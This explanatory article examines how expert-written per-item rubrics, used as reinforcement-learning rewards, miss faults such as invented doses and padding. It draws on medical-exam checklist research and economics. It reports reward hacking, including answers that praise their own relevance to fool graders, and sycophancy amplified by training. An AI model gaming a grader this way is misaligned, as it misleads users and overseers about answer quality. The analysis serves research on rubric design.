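# Failures that expert-written rubrics do not anticipate

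## What is a per-item rubric, and how does it become a training reward?

A per-item rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to one particular question, such as a prompt that a user might type into a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT). Specialists such as doctors often write the list, and each criterion is a yes-or-no requirement worth a stated number of points. Another language model, the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the points add up to a score. Developers first used these scores to compare finished models, and now also use them as rewards in training. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

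A rubric covers only what its writers thought of. An answer can meet every criterion and still contain a false claim, harmful advice or pages of padding, and it loses no points for these faults if no criterion mentions them. This matters more in training than in evaluation, because training repeats the same scoring hundreds of thousands of times and shifts the model a little each time.

### Tasks without an answer key

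Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, is simplest when a program can check the result. A maths answer can be compared with the correct one, and code can be run against tests. Medical advice, legal memos and research reports have no such check. Many different answers would be acceptable, and an accurate answer can still leave out the urgent part or bury it among other details. *RuACT* (2026) argues for rubrics on the grounds that quality in open-ended tasks has several dimensions, and no single verifier covers them.

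The older solution is to collect many human comparisons ("this answer is better than that one") and train a reward model to predict them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models need large numbers of comparisons and overfit to superficial features like length and formatting. Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, uses written principles and applies the same ones to every prompt. A rubric also consists of written principles, but it belongs to one prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe this in Bayesian terms, with the fixed principles as a prior over criteria and the rubric as that prior updated after reading the question.

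The standard physician-written example is HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025. It consists of 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria by 262 physicians across 60 countries (Liu and Liu, 2025, *Dissecting HealthBench*), with a median of 11 criteria per conversation (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *ClinConsensus*). The physicians' work took eleven months (*Health-SCORE*, 2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, an answer earns 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and it loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*). In the large subset of HealthBench that Agnoli, Barna and colleagues used, about 30% of the criteria describe content to avoid.

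OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the grading. Agnoli and colleagues repeated OpenAI's check of this grader on 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded. On macro-F1, an agreement measure with a maximum of 1, the grader scored 0.71 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.68 against one another. The grader therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, but at this level of agreement many single verdicts are open to dispute. Liu and Liu caution that most of the conversations are synthetic and that 85% are in English.

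Writing such criteria is slow. For ClinConsensus, a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 clinical cases, Zheng and colleagues report 8 to 16 physician-hours to write each case with its rubric, 2 to 4 more for review, and a total cost of around 1.6 million yuan. They settled on 30 criteria per case after a pilot in which shorter lists missed core content and longer ones included minor details. Physicians also answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians scored those answers against the rubrics. The answers met about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. A rubric score therefore measures how much of a list an answer covers, and a competent answer can miss most of the list.

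Benchmarks with expert rubrics now also exist for law, finance and consulting, and *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes one for research reports, ResearcherBench. Experienced AI researchers wrote 931 criteria for its 65 questions, with weights from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (core finding).

### From criteria to a number

Give criterion *k* the weight $w_k$, positive for something wanted and negative for something unwanted. The grader returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion holds for the answer and $g_k = 0$ if it does not. The usual rubric score is

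$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

or in words, the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. HealthBench scores answers this way, and Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use the same formula as a training reward.

In an invented example, a parent writes that their five-week-old baby has a fever and asks what to do. A paediatrician has written four criteria, and the policy has produced two answers.

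| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical assessment | +10 | yes | yes |
| Asks what the baby's temperature is | +5 | yes | yes |
| Advises keeping the child hydrated | +3 | no | yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −5 | no | no |
| Rubric score | | 15/18 = 0.83 | 18/18 = 1.00 |

Answer A is a few sentences long. Answer B covers the same ground, mentions fluids, and gets a perfect score. But it also includes a dose of a fever medicine that the model made up, and eight more paragraphs that nobody asked for. A doctor would surely prefer that the parent got answer A.

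The first three criteria in the table are presence-based, meaning that an answer satisfies them by including something, such as a fact, a warning, a question or a bit of formatting. The aspirin criterion is absence-based, because an answer satisfies it by leaving something out. A negative weight does not always mean that a criterion is absence-based. Gunjal and colleagues print a sample rubric for a question about severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in which one criterion, with a weight of −1, penalizes answers that do *not* mention the risks of correcting the acidosis too fast. An answer avoids that penalty by adding a sentence, so the criterion works as a presence-based one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sort criteria this way in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They also count as absence-based any criterion for which the grader must check whether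 a statement is true. In the rubrics they examined, presence-based criteria hold most of the weight.

### From a number to a changed model

Most of the work on rubric rewards uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, 16 in the experiments of both Gunjal and Mahmoud, and these differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The grader scores each one. The algorithm then turns each reward $R_j$ into an advantage, which says how far the answer stands above or below its own group:

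$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. It then moves to the next prompt. The medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues made five passes through 12,519 training prompts, with about a million graded answers in total. The policy receives the prompt but never the rubric, which affects it only through the reward.

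Suppose we add two more invented answers to the fever question. Answer C urges urgent assessment and says that much depends on how high the temperature is, but it does not ask for the temperature, so it earns 10 of the 18 points. Answer D meets all three positive criteria but loses 5 points for recommending aspirin, so it earns 13. In eighteenths, the rewards of A, B, C and D are 15, 18, 10 and 13. Their mean is 14 and their standard deviation is about 2.9, which gives advantages of +0.34 for A, +1.37 for B, −1.37 for C and −0.34 for D. The update reinforces answer B four times as strongly as answer A. Because the reward is one number for the entire answer, the update also reinforces B's made-up dose.

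Mahmoud and colleagues write the reward in a slightly different form, which also gives credit for each negative criterion that the answer avoids:

$$R' = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Under this variant, answer A scores (15 + 5)/23 = 0.87, answer B still scores 1.00, and a blank page scores 5/23 = 0.22 instead of the zero it gets under the usual formula. GRPO's advantages stay the same, because within one prompt the variant only adds the same constant to every numerator (5 here) and changes the constant denominator (from 18 to 23). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes both changes.

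*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the HealthBench rule, which lets a single answer score below zero and clips only the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1. Autorubric, the grading software of Rao and Callison-Burch, clips the score of each answer. An answer that only recommended aspirin would score −0.28 under the HealthBench rule and 0 under Autorubric's. An empty answer also scores 0, so training on clipped scores would not favor it over the aspirin answer. Other schemes are simpler, such as *RubricArmor* (2026), which drops the weights and takes the fraction of criteria met, and some do not add up points at all.

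Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI were among the first to use rubrics for training as well as evaluation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and used GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Because expert rubrics were scarce, they had stronger models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Each criterion had a label that set its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a "pitfall". They worded the pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), which amounts to the variant formula above.

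Their best results came from having the grader read the whole rubric and give one overall mark. The resulting policy beat one whose grader gave marks out of ten without a rubric, by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Because HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, a gain there is little evidence of improvement in qualities that rubrics tend to leave out. GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, but the gain there is smaller and concerns knowledge more than advice.

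In a side experiment in the same paper, policies trained on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics scored 34.8%. Policies trained on model-written rubrics scored 35.9%, or 32.0% when the model wrote the rubrics without a reference answer. Policies trained on marks out of ten, given without a rubric or a reference answer, scored 23.9%. The near tie between physicians and models matters because much of the experimental evidence on rubric training, including that of Mahmoud and colleagues, comes from model-written rubrics.

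### Omissions and grader errors

The made-up dose in answer B and the eight surplus paragraphs are both omissions, because they matter and no criterion addresses them. The grader judged all four criteria correctly, and 18/18 is the correct score for that rubric. Rezaei and colleagues give a milder case from chemistry. The prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only criterion awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that says so gets full marks whether or not it adds an unneeded remark about solubility in acid.

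A grader error is a different fault, in which the grader gives credit for a criterion that the answer does not meet. Answer C, for example, remarked that much depends on the temperature. If the grader accepts this as meeting "asks what the baby's temperature is", answer C's score rises to 15 points, the group's mean rises from 14 to 15.25, and answer A's advantage falls from +0.34 to −0.14. The update now makes answer A less likely, even though it did ask for the temperature.

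This happens with real graders. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader still awarded the criterion. To measure how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the criterion in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When, as a control, they deleted generic statements and kept the required content, the graders upheld 93.1% and 95.0% of the awards respectively, so the required content did make some difference.

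Mahmoud and colleagues separate grader errors from rubric omissions by changing one thing at a time. To find grader errors, they keep the rubric and the answers the same and regrade with a stronger panel of three frontier models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader on medical prompts, the share of newly awarded credit that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error, about a third of the total, was crediting a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. To find omissions, they keep the strong judges and remove the rubric. If the judges prefer one answer with the rubric and another without it, the fault is in the rubric, and a better grader will not fix it.

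## Why do experts leave failures out of a rubric?

Carelessness explains some omissions, but most result from what experts are able to list, when they write the rubric, which rules they follow and how much time they have. A more careful paediatrician could have caught the made-up dose in answer B by adding a fifth criterion, "does not invent a medicine dose". But the next answer might invent a vaccination schedule, blame the fever on teething, or reassure the parent so warmly that they stay at home. Teachers and medical examiners had the same difficulty long before anyone trained a language model with rubrics.

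### A list of good content ends, a list of faults does not

A doctor can write down the limited number of facts, warnings and questions that belong in a good answer to a medical question, but nobody can list every way an answer might become misleading, bloated, overconfident or subtly false. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is probably why the rubrics they studied leave failures out.

An expert has to anticipate a fault to write a criterion against it. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional questions in fields such as law and finance, let its experts give criteria negative weights as low as −10. One negative criterion penalizes an answer for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code on a question where that section is irrelevant. An answer can discuss any of the hundreds of other equally irrelevant sections without penalty.

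Mahmoud and colleagues measured how lopsided the resulting lists are by adding up the weight given to each type of criterion. They took 500 prompts, with 12,956 criteria (about 26 each), from RubricHub, a large collection of rubrics that language models generated from reference answers. A language model sorted the criteria by what each requires the grader to check. The researchers did the same for HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote.

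| What the grader has to check | Example | RubricHub | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| A topic comes up | Discusses treatment options | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Several items appear | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| A specific fact appears | States that blood plasma increases more than red cells in pregnancy | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| A safety warning appears | Advises seeing a healthcare provider | 8.4% | 18.6% |
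| Style | Uses language a layperson can follow | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence-based** | | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| Statements are true | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Something is absent | Does not make up eligibility rules | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence-based** | | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |
| Other | | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Almost half of the weight in RubricHub goes to criteria that each reward stating a particular fact. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are less one-sided, partly because some criteria carry negative points, but presence-based criteria still outweigh absence-based ones by more than three to one.

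A language model did the sorting, and some of its decisions look odd. For example, the sample criterion for style in HealthBench reads "Non-health professionals in this context have low health literacy", which isn't a requirement. Such mistakes shift weight between neighbouring categories, but it would take a great many of them to overturn a split of 90 to 9. The HealthBench figure is also lower than the 30% of criteria that Agnoli and colleagues counted as describing content to avoid. The two figures don't really conflict, because Agnoli and colleagues ignored the criteria's weights and used a subset of the benchmark.

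Criteria differ in how many faults they cover, so the 8.6% figure does not measure how much the rubrics leave out. A criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers, in principle, an unlimited number of faults, while a criterion against Section 355 covers one. Nobody has established what the right share would be. The percentages describe where a policy can earn points, and it can earn nearly all of them by adding material to its responses.

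### Authors write before the answers exist

An author could narrow the list of possible faults by looking at the ones a model actually commits, but most authors finish the rubric before training starts, when the trained policy hasn't written anything yet. Rezaei and colleagues argue that criteria written at this stage, whether by people or models, cannot realistically cover every pattern that turns up later. They cite a habit that other researchers saw emerge during rubric training, in which answers began by claiming that the advice they were about to give was the most relevant, and the grader often accepted the claim. A chemist writing criteria about gas tests has no reason to expect answers to praise themselves.

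The limewater rubric from the same paper, which gives full marks with or without a needless remark about acid, also fails to penalize a more serious fault. The answer without that remark claims that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is false because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Rezaei and colleagues present the claim as a merit that the rubric fails to reward, so the researchers who picked the example missed the error too. People can miss this kind of fault even with the answer in front of them, and experts writing a rubric don't have the answer to look at.

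Some projects deliberately keep rubric writers from seeing the answers. In *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares machine-written rubrics with human ones, annotators write 2 to 10 yes-or-no items from the instruction alone, and the protocol strictly excludes any criterion that depends on the features of a particular answer. This guards against bias, because someone who has already seen two answers may write criteria that suit the one they prefer. But a fault is a feature of a particular answer, so the rule also removes most of the chances to write a penalty. The protocol does allow criteria for needs that the instruction only implies. Its example is a walking tour for elderly people, which implies rest breaks and accessible routes, but these are also things to include rather than faults to penalize.

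Sample answers might help rubric authors list more failures. But the samples come from models that exist when the author writes the rubric, and training then moves the policy toward whatever the rubric rewards.

### Rules that define completeness by the ideal answer

The human-written rubrics of Rezaei and colleagues, the expert rubrics in *PRBench* and those in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, follow nearly the same guidelines. Each criterion should be atomic, meaning that it tests a single thing. It should also be objective, which in *PRBench* means that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it. Together, the criteria should be "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", a phrase from management consulting for a list without overlaps or gaps.

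The first two rules make grading more reliable. Criteria that combined two requirements caused about a third of the grader errors that Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued, and atomic criteria prevent errors of that kind. But some qualities are lost when they are turned into yes-or-no checks. The *GIM* guidelines, for example, mark "The response is clearly formatted to be easy to read" as a bad criterion and "Uses a bullet-point list" as a good one. Any grader can check for bullet points, but the rubric's author cared about whether the answer was easy to read, and an answer full of bullet points can be hard to read. The rewrite also replaces a judgement about the whole answer with a reward for including something. Proportion, emphasis and tact are hard to test one at a time, so they are likely to be replaced in the same way or left out.

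Experts can follow instructions to write an exhaustive rubric and still leave out failures, because the instructions ask them to cover the ideal answer. Under the *GIM* guidelines, the criteria should be so complete that a reader could reconstruct the ideal answer from the rubric alone. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives similar tips, which tell rubric writers to think of everything they would want in a perfect response and to give each element its own criterion. A rubric can meet this standard without containing any penalties, and an answer with every one of those elements would then get full marks even if it also included an invented dose. *GIM* also sets a maximum of 20 criteria per task, so in a complicated case even the ideal answer may not fit.

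People who write guidelines do see part of the problem. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* warns against rubrics that consist only of criteria like "mentions A" and "mentions B". *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for the Saudi dialect of Arabic, follows the atomic and exhaustive rules, but labels each criterion as either having a clear right answer or calling for an opinion, as with the naturalness of the language. It also has negative criteria, on which the best possible score is zero, given when the error is absent. The standard rules therefore allow a rubric to score qualities like naturalness, though criteria that call for an opinion will probably produce more disputed verdicts.

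Quality control tends to follow the same pattern as the authoring rules. For *PRBench*, a second expert reviewed each finished rubric and marked every criterion "agree" or "disagree". The experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, which is good evidence that the listed criteria are sound. But these marks gave reviewers no way to record missing criteria, so the figure doesn't measure omissions.

### Limited time explains only part of it

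Expert hours are expensive, as ClinConsensus found, and trying to anticipate faults would take even more of them. Rubric authors therefore have to choose their criteria, and a criterion against a specific mistake is often a poor choice. If one answer in 50 makes the mistake, the chance that no answer in a training group of 16 makes it is 0.98 to the power of 16, or about 72%. In those groups, the criterion would not change the ranking of the answers. A criterion for a fact that half the answers mention would separate the answers in almost every group, so an author who wants to distinguish good answers from mediocre ones will sensibly choose the fact. This reasoning fails if training makes the mistake more common, which the author cannot know in advance.

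The figures for RubricHub suggest that lack of time isn't the main cause. A language model can write criteria quickly, and the RubricHub lists are more than twice as long as the median HealthBench list of 11. If experts left out failures mainly because they ran out of time, a larger share of the machine-written criteria should penalize failures, but the share is far smaller. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts differ and a model that works from a reference answer will naturally turn that answer's contents into criteria. Still, more effort of the same kind seems mostly to add facts that a response should mention.

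### What university markers notice too late

Universities have graded essays and projects against fixed lists of criteria on a large scale since the 1990s, long enough to find out what goes wrong. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, the education researcher D. Royce Sadler (2009) looked at assignments with no single correct answer. In the schemes he criticizes, a teacher scores the work on each criterion, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, which is also how a rubric reward is calculated.

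Sadler describes a situation that many of his colleagues recognized, in which a teacher reads an essay, judges its quality, and finds that the total from the criteria doesn't match that judgment. Sometimes the teacher knows exactly why, because the list omits a quality that turned out to be crucial. Sadler calls this an "emergent" criterion because it emerges from reading the work. The teacher isn't allowed to use it, since publishing the list amounts to a promise that nothing else will count.

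When the total disagrees with their overall judgement, many teachers change the marks on the listed criteria until the two match, though they don't much like to talk about it. This is bad procedure, but it limits the damage from omissions in the marking scheme. A language model that returns one verdict per criterion has no overall judgement to reconcile with the total, so the more faithfully it follows the rubric, the more an omission affects the score.

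Sadler thinks lists of criteria fall short for reasons beyond a lack of foresight. Any list is a sample from a larger pool. Published lists for written work usually have 6 to 12 criteria, and Sadler once compiled a collection of more than 50 that was still incomplete. Experienced readers also recognize some qualities from having read a great deal but cannot put them into words, so those qualities cannot go on a list. He does not think adding criteria would solve the problem, because qualities can matter in combination. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and judging each criterion separately ignores all of them.

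Sadler proposes a strict test for whether a list of criteria is good enough. It should be impossible to find, create or adapt a work that is clearly outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion, or one that is strong on every criterion but isn't actually good. Training against a rubric comes close to running the second half of this test, because the algorithm makes hundreds of thousands of attempts to find answers that are strong on every criterion. If such an answer can be bad, training is a good way to find one.

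Sadler bases the article on conversations with academics and his own reasoning. He doesn't count how often the two kinds of judgement disagree, and for numbers we have to look to medicine. He also acknowledges that overall judgement has weaknesses. Markers get tired, grow stricter or more lenient as they go, and mark a mediocre essay lower when it follows several excellent ones.

### Checklists and overall ratings in medical examinations

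Medical schools test practical skills in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move through timed stations, each with a simulated patient or a procedure to carry out, while an examiner scores them. The examiner may use a checklist of actions, usually marked yes or no, or a global rating scale, which asks for an expert's judgement of broader qualities such as fluency or overall competence. Researchers have compared the two methods for decades, and their comparisons are the closest thing to a long-run experiment on what a list of criteria misses.

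Much of the case against checklists goes back to Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998), in *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*. They tested 53 surgery residents, with one to six years of training, as they operated on models at eight stations. Two surgeons marked at each station, one using a checklist and then a global scale, the other using only a global scale. Scores were more consistent across stations for the global scales (0.89 after a checklist, 0.85 alone) than for the checklist (0.79). Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the global scale raised this to 71%. So the surgeons saw signs of skill that the checklists didn't record. Filling in the checklist first didn't make the global ratings better.

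Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) made the same criticism in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. The usual explanation is that checklists reward thoroughness. A student who asks every question on the list gets every point, while an experienced doctor who needs only four questions to reach the diagnosis gets four. A rubric may similarly reward a long answer that covers every criterion.

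Wood and Pugh (2019) doubted that the finding held in general, because it rested mainly on two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from three rounds of an examination for internal medicine residents in their first four years. Only one station had ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. They concluded that checklists can capture growing expertise, and that examiners should choose between the formats based on the examination's purpose.

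Other results that favour checklists, or at least don't count against them, are not hard to find:

- Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, assessed 39 medical students with detailed checklists and 57 with a single overall rating per station. The two formats were equally reliable and agreed about equally well with a multiple-choice test.
- In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (2013), both formats separated 45 physicians by level of skill in heart ultrasound, and the checklist was the more reliable of the two. Its items had five steps each instead of a plain yes or no.
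- Emergency care gave the opposite result. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (2014) reports on 144 residents whose checklist scores had poor reliability and correlated only weakly (0.19) with an overall rating of the same performance.

A systematic review of research up to February 2013 found 45 studies that used both checklists and global rating scales in simulated assessments of health professionals. Checklist and global scores correlated at 0.76 across the 16 studies that reported the correlation. Agreement between two examiners was similar for checklists (0.81) and global scales (0.78), but global scores were more consistent across stations (0.80 versus 0.69). The reviewers judged checklists more favourably than earlier work had, but thought global scales may better capture the finer elements of expertise.

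A correlation of 0.76 means that a good checklist and an expert's judgement rank candidates similarly. This is reassuring if rubrics are used to evaluate models, but less so if they are used as a reward, because the candidates in these examinations were trying to practise medicine well. None of them had rehearsed against the checklist thousands of times with no other feedback, as a model trained on a rubric might.

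The most instructive study on omissions is a smaller one, *Comparing the use of global rating scale with checklists* (Ma, Zalunardo and colleagues, 2011). The researchers filmed 34 first-year residents inserting a catheter into a large neck vein on a simulator. Trained evaluators scored the films with a 10-item checklist, a 21-item checklist and a global scale. Every resident they judged competent scored at least 80% on the checklists. So did 11 of the 13 they judged not competent, though the paper's accuracy figures imply 10 for each checklist. A low checklist score was therefore a reliable sign of poor performance, but a high one was weak evidence of competence.

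All eleven had made serious errors. Five broke sterility, four let go of the guidewire, which can then slip into the patient's vein, and two needed more than six attempts to find the vein. Neither checklist had an item for the number of attempts. The longer checklist did include "Never let go of the guidewire" and "Maintain sterile technique", but every item counted equally, so a resident who let go of the wire lost only one point in 21 and could still score 95%. Its writers had foreseen the fault but given it too little weight. Since the evaluators' own judgement was the standard of competence, the study cannot prove that the global scale was right. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the errors were dangerous by any standard.

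Checklists for procedures often seem to leave out safety. Ma and colleagues cite a 2008 systematic review in which 30–50% of such checklists didn't assess infection control and safety. The intended setting also appears to matter. *Measuring competence in central venous catheterization* (2014) compared 25 checklists for this procedure. Infection control accounted for an average of 60% of the items in checklists for use with real patients, but 11% in those for simulators, presumably because a simulator can't get an infection.

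Examiners have responded by changing their checklists. According to *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, checklists have moved from plain yes-or-no items towards a few key features and unequal weights. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, cite earlier research on physical examinations in which short lists of items that help distinguish competing diagnoses gave more generalizable scores than lists that covered everything.

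## What does theory predict for qualities the reward does not score?

When a rubric leaves something out, the training update differs from the one a complete rubric would have produced. Rezaei and colleagues prove a limit on the size of that difference.

Suppose a complete list of criteria existed. Some are in the rubric, with weights $w_E$ and yes-or-no grades $f_E$, and the rest are omissions, with weights $w_I$ and grades $f_I$. The true reward for an answer is $U = w_E \cdot f_E + w_I \cdot f_I$, but training uses only $R = w_E \cdot f_E$. Write $\nabla \log \pi$ for the change to the policy's parameters that would make a given answer more likely. A training step follows the policy gradient, which is the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the policy's answers, with each answer multiplied by its reward. The gap between the true gradient $g_U$ and the actual gradient $g_R$ is therefore

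$$g_U - g_R = \mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi \cdot Y], \qquad Y = w_I \cdot f_I$$

where $Y$ is the value of the unlisted criteria that the answer meets. No update can make every answer more likely at once, so $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero, and subtracting the mean of $Y$ changes nothing. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\nabla \log \pi\|^2}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\nabla \log \pi\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

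The last step holds because each grade is 0 or 1, so $Y$ can never be larger in size than $\|w_I\|_1$, the total weight of the unlisted criteria with minus signs ignored. (The printed proof has equals signs in the final steps where it needs "at most", but the result stands.)

The middle expression is more informative than the final one. If every answer meets an unlisted criterion, or none does, the criterion adds nothing to the variance of $Y$, so it does no damage at that step. In the fever example, the missing criterion "does not invent a medicine dose" matters only once some answers invent a dose and others don't.

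The proposition is only a weak reason to write longer rubrics. It limits the size of the gap but not its direction, so an unscored quality could improve, decline or stay the same. Nobody can compute the limit, because that would require the weights of criteria nobody has thought of. Adding a correct criterion lowers the limit but does not necessarily narrow the gap. Suppose two unlisted criteria always occur together in fever answers, +5 for explaining what each temperature reading means and −5 for burying the urgent advice. They cancel out, and the gap is zero. If the rubric's author adds only the first, a gap opens. Rezaei and colleagues describe their method as tightening the limit, not as recovering the full list of criteria.

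The proof also assumes that true quality is a weighted sum. Few doctors would rate a reply as mostly good if it made nine good points and recommended a lethal dose. Treating combinations of criteria as separate criteria would preserve the weighted sum, but it would greatly increase the weight on criteria the rubric leaves out.

### Which way an unscored quality moves

A result about flattery supplies the missing direction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, ask why models agree more with users' mistakes after training on human preferences. Their theorem covers any fixed reward $r$, so it applies to rubric scores too. Let $g$ measure some behaviour, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the training, meaning how far the policy may move from the base model in pursuit of reward. For weak training, the average amount of the behaviour changes by

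$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[g] \approx \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, r)$$

If a behaviour is more common in the base model's high-scoring answers than in its low-scoring ones, the covariance between the behaviour and the score is positive, and training increases the behaviour even though no criterion mentions it. If the covariance is negative, the behaviour becomes rarer. If the behaviour is unrelated to the score, training doesn't push it either way, but its frequency can still drift because each update depends on a small group of sampled answers. A quirk may happen to appear in the best answer of one group and the worst of the next.

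Suppose 10% of the base model's answers contain a made-up dose, and these answers score 0.8 while all others score 0.7. Under the theorem's exact form, the share of answers with a made-up dose rises to about 15% at $\beta = 5$ and 45% at $\beta = 20$. If only one base answer in 1,000 had contained a made-up dose, the share would still be below 1% at $\beta = 20$. A fault that is already fairly common therefore grows fastest in absolute terms.

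Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then sampled several answers to each question from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more samples, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theorem predicts. This procedure selects among answers without changing the model, so it tests the theory under simpler conditions than real training.

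Strong training can reverse the direction in which an unscored quality changes. For example, answers with a made-up dose might usually score 0.5, below the 0.7 of other answers, but receive all of the few perfect scores. Gentle training would then make made-up doses less common, while hard training, which concentrates on the very best scores, would make them more common. A check early in a run could therefore be misleading about how common they will be at the end.

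The same reasoning explains why incomplete rubrics can work. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a paper on refining rubrics, derives a formula in which the gain in overall quality equals the increase in the probability of satisfying the rubric times the quality gap between answers that satisfy it and answers that don't. If replies that get the listed facts right also tend to be better in other ways, training on those facts improves the other qualities too. The formula assumes that the policy stays as close to its starting point as the rubric allows, so the mix of answers within each of the two groups stays the same. Long training can break this assumption because it gives the policy time to find answers that satisfy the rubric but are unlike what the base model usually wrote.

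An unscored good quality declines when it is associated with low scores. This can happen because it competes with the scored qualities for effort or space, or because the behaviour that earns points also does harm.

### Workers paid for some of their tasks

In the economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider how a worker divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

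In the model, a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills, which the test measures, and $t_2$ into higher-order thinking, which it doesn't, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$. If the test is perfectly accurate, and the teacher would do some of both, the best bonus per unit of measured skill is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits to the school of a little more of each kind of effort. $C_{12}$ is the amount by which extra work on basic skills raises the marginal cost of work on thinking, and $C_{22}$ is the amount by which work on thinking raises its own marginal cost. If the tasks compete for the teacher's time, $C_{12}$ is positive and the bonus should be smaller than $B_1$. If they help each other, $C_{12}$ is negative and the bonus should be larger than $B_1$. So whether the school should reward the measurable part depends on how it interacts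 with the rest.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a case in which the best bonus is zero. A building contractor can divide attention freely between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, a fixed wage is better, because any bonus for punctuality draws all the contractor's attention to it. This result holds only because they assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

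A base model is a little like the salaried contractor. Earlier training has already made its answers fairly accurate and not too long, and the rubric then adds a bonus for some qualities. The comparison is imperfect because a policy doesn't get tired, but the length of an answer, the reader's patience, and how much a small model can learn at once are still limited.

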